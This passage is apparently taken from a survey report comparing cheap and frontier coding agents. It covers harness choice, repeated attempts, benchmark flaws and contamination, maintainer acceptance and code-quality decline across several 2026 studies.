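With extra attempts for both models, Opus 4.5 beats GPT-5.4 nano by only 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. If each Opus run costs about $1.05, 32 runs cost more than $30 per task, compared with $1.25 for the whole nano system. At equal spending, Opus gets only one attempt, so comparing the nano system with a single Opus run is reasonably fair for a buyer with about a dollar per task. It is less fair as a measure of ability because it doesn't show what Opus could do with eight attempts.

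Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test at equal cost in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave teams of ten Qwen3.8-27B agents long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or writing a formal proof. The agents in a team shared notes, and each worked for 12 hours. One team cost about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. On eight tasks, they compared the best of five Sol agents with the best of as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy, and the Qwen teams won four.

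Their explanation is that the stronger model's results vary little between runs. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores on average

μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.16 for 5 attempts and 2.25 for 50. Suppose a strong model averages 65 points with a standard deviation of 3, and a cheap one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 12. Five attempts bring the strong model to 68.5, and 50 attempts at a tenth of the price bring the cheap one to 77.

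These tasks suit the method unusually well because they have graded scores and the agents can call the scorer while they work, so the harness can always identify the best attempt. A bug fix usually has no such scorer. Strong models can also have room to improve. In the table above, Opus 4.5 gained more on Terminal-Bench, where it solved about half the tasks, than on SWE-bench Verified, where it already solved most of them.

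### How an easy benchmark flatters the cheaper model

Good models score close together on SWE-bench Verified. In Kwok and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 were one point apart, or five tasks out of 500. GPT-5.4 nano started within about ten points of Opus, and eight attempts were enough to close the gap. Tasks that nearly every model can solve raise all scores equally, and the tasks a weaker model can't solve with any amount of sampling are too few to give a stronger model a large lead.

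The same effect is more pronounced in competition programming. On Yang and colleagues' 100 problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99% in a single attempt for 1.3 cents per problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% for 2.8 cents. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 91% to 97% by writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more examples. That put it ahead of Opus, at nearly twice the cost per problem.

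In the same study, the order reversed on 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Opus 5.5 solved 43%, V4.1 Flash solved 10%, and the other four low-cost models, including MiniMax M2.5, solved none. With up to four times the budget, V4.1 Flash's score stayed at 10% or fell to zero. It used the extra budget to draft several plans and carry out one, or to review its progress every two steps, so Yang and colleagues did not test several complete attempts. V4.1 Flash solved three of the 30 tasks, so to match Opus its extra attempts would have to succeed on ten others, and the harness would have to select a successful attempt for each.

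## Comparing whole harnesses across weaker and stronger models

Most developers choose a whole product, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, rather than adding a test loop to an otherwise unchanged harness. That product also sets the agent's instructions, tools, memory and limits. If pass rates varied widely between these products, and most for weaker models, a cheaper model could catch up with a stronger one through the choice of harness alone. Several studies from 2026 test this by running the same model in different harnesses.

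### A harness swap against a plain rerun

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the plain mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated each model's run in at least one harness, because the same agent rarely gets the same score twice. They cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which ten runs of one set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so two identical systems would appear more than 2 points apart about a third of the time. One company advertises a harness that beats Claude Code by 2.4 points on its own model, and chance alone could produce that lead.

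Liu and Han count flips, the tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did a change of harness. A change of model flipped 26%. The low rate for reruns shows that a model fails mostly the same tasks each time. If a model passed half of the tasks and every task were equally hard, a rerun would flip half of the outcomes.

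Two harnesses are hard to compare when few tasks flip between them. On 45 tasks, 13% is about six tasks. If all six favoured the same harness, the probability of so lopsided a result by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%, which just passes the usual 5% test. If five favoured one harness and one the other, it would be 22%. Liu and Han calculate that a 13-point difference on 45 tasks reaches significance only about half the time, while a 5-point difference on 445 tasks does so four times in five.

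They therefore also ran four of the models on 445 of the easier tasks. The table gives the pass rates, averaged over both runs where a harness ran twice. Claude Opus 5.5's figures cover the 391 tasks it completed in all three harnesses.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
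| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on one model, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, and a difference above 2 points was unlikely. DeepSeek's two runs show that a single run can mislead. In the first, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that disappeared when Liu and Han combined the runs.

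The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, probably because of a limit on the length of one response. Claude Code prompted Qwen to continue when it hit the limit, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 of 146 runs, though the difference could be chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did best in OpenCode, passing 27 in each of two runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent.

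Because of these exceptions, a seemingly fair test that gives a weaker and a stronger model the same harness can show a near match or a wide gap, depending on the harness. Qwen3.8-27B was 2.5 points behind DeepSeek V4.1-Flash when both ran in mini-SWE-agent and 13.5 points behind when both ran in OpenCode. No choice of harness brought any of the other three models within 9 points of Opus 5.5.

A harness can also seem worse than it is if it is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

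### A private suite with no average winner

Public benchmark tasks can leak into a model's training data, which favours some models over others. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, avoided this by using 179 tasks from four private codebases and 77 programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. The experiment compared the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models with deepagents, which works with models from any provider.

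Claude Opus 4.8 passed 48.8% of runs in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 passed 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The margins of error are wide enough that, on Opus, Anthropic's harness could be anywhere from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better than deepagents. For both models, the results don't establish that one harness is better or that the two are equal.

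Arjmandi ran the main comparison on 80 of the 256 tasks. These were all 24 tasks that only one of the two companies' harnesses had solved in a first pass, 28 that both had solved, and 28 that both had failed. This selection can show a larger difference between harnesses than a random sample would.

The near-tie for Opus combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points worse on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, so confirming it requires a new experiment. If it holds, a harness that suits short, self-contained programs may be the wrong choice for work in a large codebase, even with the same model.

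Two cheaper models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, ran only in deepagents, so Arjmandi's data cannot show whether cheaper models gain more from a better harness. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 44.9%, close enough to Opus 4.8's 50.0% that the difference could be chance, and DeepSeek V3.2 passed 19.7%.

Each run had a 20-minute limit. Of the 81 runs that reached it, 22 had already produced a correct patch but had not submitted it. Counting every timeout as a failure would penalise an agent that keeps checking after its work is correct, but a customer who never received the patch would also consider the run a failure.

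### Similar scores at very different costs

Harnesses differ much more in cost than in pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two low-cost models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a Korean summary of a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and Arena, describes the same pattern across seven models and three harnesses. Success rates barely differed between harnesses, while the cost of equal quality differed by a factor of up to five.

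In Liu and Han's data, the choice of harness affects cost much more for some models than for others. On the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's most expensive harness cost 8% more per run than its cheapest, while GLM-5.3-Flash's cost 3 to 4 times as much. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 runs in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

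Three things determine what a run costs. The first is the block of instructions and tool definitions sent with every step, which is 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The second is how much of the run's history the harness keeps, and the third is how many steps the model takes. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the least per step but took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and used the most tokens overall.

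The same arithmetic applies to a test loop, because each extra test adds a step. DeepSeek charges 3.3% of its normal input price for cached text, and the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7%. Rereading a history of 100,000 cached tokens over twenty extra steps would cost as much as 66,000 fresh input tokens at DeepSeek's ratio and 574,000 at GLM-5.3-Flash's. The same loop can therefore add much more to the cost of running one cheap model than another.

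Cost figures also depend on how a study counts cached tokens, which some harnesses include in their reported input count and others leave out. Arjmandi's software assumed that every harness counted the same way. This overstated the cost of deepagents by roughly five to eight times in the usable records, and Arjmandi had to revise the paper's conclusions. After the correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness on Opus 4.8. But 58 runs left no usage record, and the true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on what those runs cost.

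### Why a tie between harnesses does not settle the question

Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all give the model a shell, so an agent in any of them can run the repository's tests, read the failures and revise. A tie among the three is therefore weak evidence about how much this loop helps, because the comparison includes no harness without it.

One of Liu and Han's side experiments comes closer. They removed the shell from Claude Code, which normally leaves an agent with no way to run tests. Claude Opus 5 still finished within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks, apparently because it wrote most of its fixes correctly without running them. With so few tasks, a real loss of several points could go undetected. Liu and Han also did not repeat the test on a weaker model, which would bear directly on whether a loop helps cheaper models more.

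Larger differences appear when some of the harnesses restrict what the model can run. *Pairing Matters* (2026) crossed six harnesses with a group of lightweight coding models. Four of the harnesses let the model choose commands and read the output. In another design, the model fills in the result of each fixed stage and the harness controls everything else, so the model cannot decide to run a test. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a similar comparison of six harnesses and three lightweight models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which a single model's pass rate varied by up to 44 points. Without repeated runs or separate tests of each part, the comparison can't show how much of that spread comes from running code.

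The choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness. Liu and Han cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five harnesses using the same model and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

### Planning, tools and memory for weaker models

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their own harness and changed one part at a time to find out which parts help which models. They tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

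When planning is on, the harness prompts the model to write a plan before it acts and shows it the current plan at every step. Planning raised the weaker models' pass rate but also their cost. These models tended to stop before changing any code, and the plan kept them going long enough to attempt an edit. For the stronger models, planning had little effect on the pass rate but lowered the cost, mainly because the agents skipped redundant checks after editing.

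Fan and colleagues' results complicate the case for a self-testing harness. The weaker models often failed before they had anything to test, and requiring tests at the end would not have helped them get that far. The stronger models were already checking more than they needed to, so the same requirement would mostly have added cost.

The effect of tools also varied by model. Ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files helped models that were poor at writing shell commands. Models that were good at it did as well with only a shell and cost much less to run. The ready-made editing tools also automatically checked each changed Python file and reported syntax errors and undefined names. The shell-only version had no such check. Some of the weaker models' gain may therefore come from this very simple self-testing loop rather than from the tools' other features, but the experiment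 can't separate the two effects.

How a harness manages the conversation history matters most when the model's context window is small. Test logs add up, and a run can end once the conversation outgrows the window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two settings of one harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a window of only 20,480 tokens. One setting kept the full conversation and solved 43 tasks. The other solved 72 by shortening old tool output as the window filled and stepping in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a wide window, the two settings scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Fan and colleagues also found that managing the history became more valuable as the window shrank, mostly because it prevented runs from overflowing.

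Someone building a harness for a small local model may gain more from trimming test logs than from adding tests. Trimming helps much less with a cheap rented model that has a large context window.

### Do harness gains shrink as models improve?

The best-known claim about harnesses and model strength is that harnesses help less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) supports it with entries from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that ran the same model in different harnesses. With the weakest models, more complex harnesses beat mini-SWE-agent by 9.6 and 13.6 points, and the advantage shrank as the models got stronger. Leaderboard entries are weak evidence, since each team chooses what to submit and tunes its own system.

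The paper's own runs show a less regular pattern. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, but it gave more help to V3 and V3.1, which the paper ranks as intermediate in capability. It made almost no difference to V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 in OpenCode and 33.7 in mini-SWE-agent. The weakest model may have been unable to use the harness's features, and the strongest may not have needed them. If so, models in the middle gain most, and the cheapest model might be a poor choice for an elaborate harness.

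Part of the shrinkage comes from measuring gains in percentage points. Suppose a better harness multiplies a model's odds of success by 1.5. A model that passes 40% of tasks has odds of 2 to 3, which become even odds, or 50%. A model that passes 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 13.5 to 1, or 93%. The weaker model gains 10 points and the stronger one 3. On SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Opus 5.5 passes more than 93% of the easier tasks, gains would shrink even if the harness were equally useful to every model. This effect cannot explain V4-Pro's result, since a score near 34 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

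It also cannot explain figures from Ramp, a business-software company. Ramp compared each model in its maker's own harness with the same model in a generic harness that offered only a shell. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) picks out the three largest and three smallest losses from that comparison.

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Maker's harness | Generic harness | Change, in points |
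|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Moving from the generic harness to OpenAI's own multiplied Luna's odds of success by about 1.5. The same increase in odds would have taken Fable 5.2 from 73% to 80%, but it gained only 0.4 points. The two strongest models by the index lost the least when run in the generic harness, which fits micjm's claim.

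Six extreme cases are weak evidence for a trend, though. Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index, 42 and 41, but one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. The harness each company builds for its own models and the way it trains them probably matter too, along with general ability.

Luna was 30 points behind Fable in the generic harness and 21 points behind when both ran in their makers' harnesses, so the makers' harnesses removed about a third of the gap. Terra was 10.6 points behind Opus 5.5 when both ran in the generic harness, but in OpenAI's harness it scored 70.4%, almost level with Opus in the generic one at 71.2%. Opus scored lower in Anthropic's own harness, so Terra compared at least as well there. This is one of the better examples of a harness bringing a model level with a stronger one, but Ramp's harnesses differ in far more than testing, and micjm gives no margins of error.

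One proposed reason for shrinking gains is that AI companies now train models inside coding agents, rewarding them for running code and fixing what fails. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (2026), a study of agents that build machine-learning models, reports that adding search trees, separate planners or teams of workers to a plain coding agent had a poor and often negative return for capable models. A stronger model in a basic harness tended to close the lead that a specialised harness had given a weaker one. On this view, models have learned to test their own work, and a harness that enforces testing mainly helps models with less of that training.

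### Evidence that points the other way

Some studies have found the opposite trend. Wang and Huang summarise a comparison by Hu and colleagues, who tested ten models with mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. As models got stronger, harness gains fell on issue repair but rose on open-ended work in a repository. A bug fix has a narrow goal, which a strong model can often reach without help. Open-ended work has many more requirements, and a model needs some skill to use a harness that tracks them.

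Wang and Huang also describe an experiment by Starace, who ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants rather than coding tasks. Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the harness, and recorded this before the results, which is rare in this literature. Changing the harness moved a single model's score by up to 28 points, but on the harder questions the most capable model gained the most. The stronger model also often gained more points than the weaker one in the comparisons of checking steps and of the automatically tuned Meta-Harness.

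*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark of whole workflows that found the opposite, with weaker models more sensitive to their harness. Greater sensitivity does not necessarily mean that a model does better in an elaborate harness. In Liu and Han's results for the 445 easier tasks, the two weakest models were also the most sensitive, and both did best in the plain harness and worst in OpenCode.

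### A ladder of very small models

Wang and Huang tried to measure the trend directly by running four models in five harnesses. The models had 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home graphics card. Each agent had 18 tasks mixing code, files and research, and a program scored the files it left behind.

Wang and Huang designed one of the five harnesses, Mingbird, for small models. When the model declares that it has finished, Mingbird runs six checks before accepting the claim, including a test guard and a check that the promised files exist. The other four harnesses, including OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, let the model decide when it has finished. Mingbird had the highest average score at all four model sizes. Wang and Huang had registered four comparisons in advance, each against a harness called goose, and two remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

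The checks at the end explain little of the lead. Switching off all six changed the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 and 0.12 for the two smallest models and by almost nothing for the other two, and none of these changes was statistically significant. A much simpler rule, which blocks the model from repeating the same action, had a larger effect. Removing it from Mingbird lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41 and left it with no output on eight of the 18 tasks.

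The main problem for these models was that they often produced nothing to check. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the files the task required, and 85 of those 127 ended normally, as if the work were done. The share of runs with no required files was 6% in Mingbird and 69% in mini-SWE-agent. Fan and colleagues saw a similar problem in the weaker models they tested.

Wang and Huang conclude that their data cannot show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with model size. A harness that no small model could use made the advantage appear to grow. At the largest size, Mingbird and goose both scored perfectly on eight tasks, which made it appear to shrink. One of the four models also comes from a different family and may be weaker than its size suggests. Even a clear trend among these models would be weak evidence about GPT-6 Luna, which is far more capable.

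### The dispute over Freehand

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (December 2026) make the strongest form of the claim about shrinking gains. In *Freehand*, they argue that ready-made workflows, tool sets and time limits help weaker models but hold back stronger ones. Their harness gives the model a shell, lets it edit its own history and set its own time limits, and shows it a running total of tokens, cost and time. It prescribes no workflow, so the model decides whether and when to test.

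Freehand scored higher than Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each running its own company's model, in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark tested. Its average lead was 5.1 points, and it cost 49% less. With lower-tier models, the companies' own harnesses scored higher. *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026) puts their lead at 5 to 7 points, but takes the figure from another website's analysis.

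The choice of harness could greatly change the measured gap between two models. Suppose a stronger model leads a cheaper one by 20 points when each uses its own company's harness. If these average effects apply to that pair, moving both to Freehand would add about 5 points to the stronger model's score and take about 6 from the cheaper one's, widening the lead to about 31. If each used whichever harness suited it better, the lead would be about 25.

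Several things weaken Freehand as evidence about coding and testing. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*, reports that the three main models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and that the five benchmarks included desktop tasks and business automation. The widest margin came on the desktop tasks, where Astra scored 76.2% at $3.96 a task in Freehand and 68.3% at $14.94 a task in Codex. Zeng and colleagues also built the harness they were testing.

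Freehand's lead appears to conflict with Liu and Han's finding on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent, which has almost no presets, as in Claude Code, if anything slightly worse. The difference may come from the benchmarks, since Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaves strong models far more room to improve than SWE-bench Verified does. Freehand also does more than remove presets. It beat a shell-only harness that kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits, so much of the gain may come from the meter, the model's control over its history or its choice of time limits.

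Alfred and Bob built a small test of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 to check this claim, and did not find the reversal for the weaker model. Both models passed all seven ordinary tasks in either harness, and the minimal harness was 13% to 17% cheaper. As Alfred and Bob suggest, the tasks were probably too easy for Haiku to need the extra structure.

Their eighth task, the slow build that the structured harness kept cutting off, supports a narrower part of Freehand's argument. Both models spent eight to ten turns struggling with the time limit. When they could choose the limit, they picked a longer one and finished in three turns. Too short a limit especially harms a self-testing loop because it cuts off the slow test suites that the loop depends on.

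Neither account found that a required workflow helped Opus 5.5, a strong model. Only Zeng and colleagues directly compared more and less structured harnesses for a weaker model on work that it often fails, and their result favours structure. It does not show which part of the structure helps, and Fan and colleagues' experiments suggest that planning and simple tools could help without added testing.

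### Tuning a harness to one model

If the best harness depends on the model, a builder could use software to search for it. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) applies one such search procedure across programming languages as well as models. It notes that two multilingual benchmarks already ship a separate version of the agent for each language, so builders have been adapting harnesses by hand for some time.

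In *Harness Evolution, Rethought*, automatic harness tuning on terminal tasks did not improve on the untuned baseline. Repeated attempts with the same budget did better.

A harness can also have a second copy of the model review each step that the first proposes before running it. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested this on chemistry tasks. The benefit over an automatically tuned harness was larger for stronger models. With the weakest of the four, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it saw and made the results worse. Runs with review were also slower, averaging 237 seconds compared with 100 in mini-SWE-agent. This suggests that review by a copy of itself may not help a cheap model. In Zhang and colleagues' checking experiments, by contrast, the critic was a different model from most of the agents it reviewed, and it judged their finished work by running it.

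Companies can also tune in the other direction, training the model to suit the harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on one harness's runs lost as much as 29 points in another, while untrained versions varied far less. *Finding the Right Fit* describes Polar, a method that trains a model through an existing harness. One model gained 0.6 points when Polar trained it in Qwen Code, its own company's harness, and 22.6 points in Codex. The small gain in Qwen Code suggests that the model already suited that harness.

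This could explain why GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra did so much worse when Ramp moved them out of OpenAI's harness, although neither Ramp's figures nor micjm's post shows how OpenAI trained them. It also means that the unfamiliar tools in a new self-testing harness may hurt a cheap model more than the tests help it. The safe baseline is the same model run at least twice in its maker's harness.

Continued work on a harness does not always improve it either. Liu and Han cite a study in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested one model with 35 consecutive releases of the same harness. The later releases did not score significantly higher, and they used nearly twice as many tokens.

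## What a passing score leaves out

A cheaper model that matches a stronger one on one set of tests may still do worse work. DeepSWE has 113 original coding tasks, each with a hand-written grader that returns a pass or a fail. Two low-cost models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and two much stronger ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on it. On a newer benchmark, ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models' scores spanned 34.8 points, and DeepSeek fell from third place to sixth.

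### The same models on expert-written tasks

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks from Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers. Engineers wrote each task as a ticket for a codebase they knew well, and their solutions had never been public. The median ticket has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of about 33 in the original SWE-bench.

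Results are graded with partial credit, using rubrics that have a median of ten weighted criteria. Nearly all the criteria are tests that the grader runs. Some are important enough to be "blockers", which cap the score if the run fails them. For example, a run that meets criteria worth 0.85 but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60 scores 0.60. Some tasks also have "gates", such as leaving the repository's own tests untouched, and failing one reduces the score to zero.

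Each model attempted each task five times.

| Model | Score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit in at least one of five runs | Median steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 127 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 166 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 137 |
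| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 160 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 73 |

DeepSeek's five runs together earned full credit on only 9 tasks, so even picking the best run for each task would have left it far behind a single run by Opus or Astra. It also took about five times as many steps as Astra, so it had plenty of chances to test its work.

Vrdoljak and colleagues call the comparison with DeepSWE "indicative rather than controlled", because the two benchmarks use different tasks, harnesses and scoring. Partial credit explains some of the difference in results. If only runs with full credit counted, Opus would lead DeepSeek by 23.6 points instead of 34.8. The blockers and gates narrowed Opus's lead. Without them, Opus would have scored 3.7 points higher and DeepSeek 1.1 points higher. Tools are a less likely cause of the difference. DeepSeek had file-editing tools here and only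 a shell on DeepSWE, but in Liu and Han's harness comparison it did at least as well with such tools as without them.

Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the tasks, which the team selected for difficulty. Toptal also has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks separate models. On this evidence, harder and less familiar work lowers the scores of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash much more than those of Opus or Astra. The effect does not strictly follow price, since Qwen 3.8 Max, one of Alibaba's more expensive models, scored about the same as DeepSeek.

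### Flawed tests and remembered answers

Much of the evidence for cheaper models comes from SWE-bench Verified, including the result in which GPT-5.4 nano matched Claude Opus 4.5. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required implementation details that the issue never specified. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not describe.

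Even if the other 362 tasks are sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are flawed. Epoch AI put the share lower, at 5% to 10%.

Strict tests reject correct fixes from any model, but they probably lower stronger models' scores more, because stronger models write more correct fixes. If no model could pass those 82 tasks honestly, honest scores could not exceed about 84%, and models of quite different ability could score close together just below that limit. Strict tests therefore tend to make a cheaper model look closer to a stronger one than it is.

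A model can also pass a task because it remembers details of the fix. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from some of them. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

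Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than many of the differences between models in this literature. OpenAI did not compare cheap and expensive models, so it is unknown which benefit more from memory. Arjmandi's private codebases avoid this problem, but most other comparisons used public tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing the new benchmark. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best model had passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through loose tests, good guesses or memory. The audit did not show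 whether weaker or stronger models gain more from loose tests.

### What maintainers would merge

A project might refuse a patch even if it passes fair tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

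The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, a model's score was 24.2 points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

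Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the issue properly. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study.

The maintainers might judge the agents' work differently if the agents could revise it after a review, as human contributors can. METR did not give them that chance, and expects better prompts to fix many of the problems. A self-testing harness could help with some of them, for instance by running the project's style checker, but it cannot check unwritten conventions.

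The study can't show whether maintainers would be harder on cheaper models, because it compared successive models instead of cheap and expensive ones from the same date. The only hint suggests the opposite. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, so the tests may have overstated the progress of newer models. That difference has a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counts only models that were the best of their time, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

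### Code that the agent has to extend

Poor code causes the most trouble when someone has to change it later, and most benchmarks stop before then. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own work across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a search tool for Python files, then adds other languages, structural patterns and automatic fixes. Each stage starts from the code the agent left behind, without the earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests.

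The benchmark measures two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. Each function has a mass of

CC × √SLOC

where CC, its cyclomatic complexity, is roughly the number of separate paths through it, and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20, and five functions of 25 lines with a CC of 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

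Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved a whole problem. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. On average, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as code in 473 open-source Python projects.

The table compares models from the same company, first using the paper's results and then newer ones from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. The second column shows the share of stages on which the code passed all the tests of its main features.

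| Model and effort setting | Stages passing core tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, high | 53.1% | 0.66 | 0.42 | $0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 | $3.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 57.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 | $1.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol, very high | 68.4% | 0.75 | 0.36 | $2.64 |
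| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 65.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 | $0.91 |

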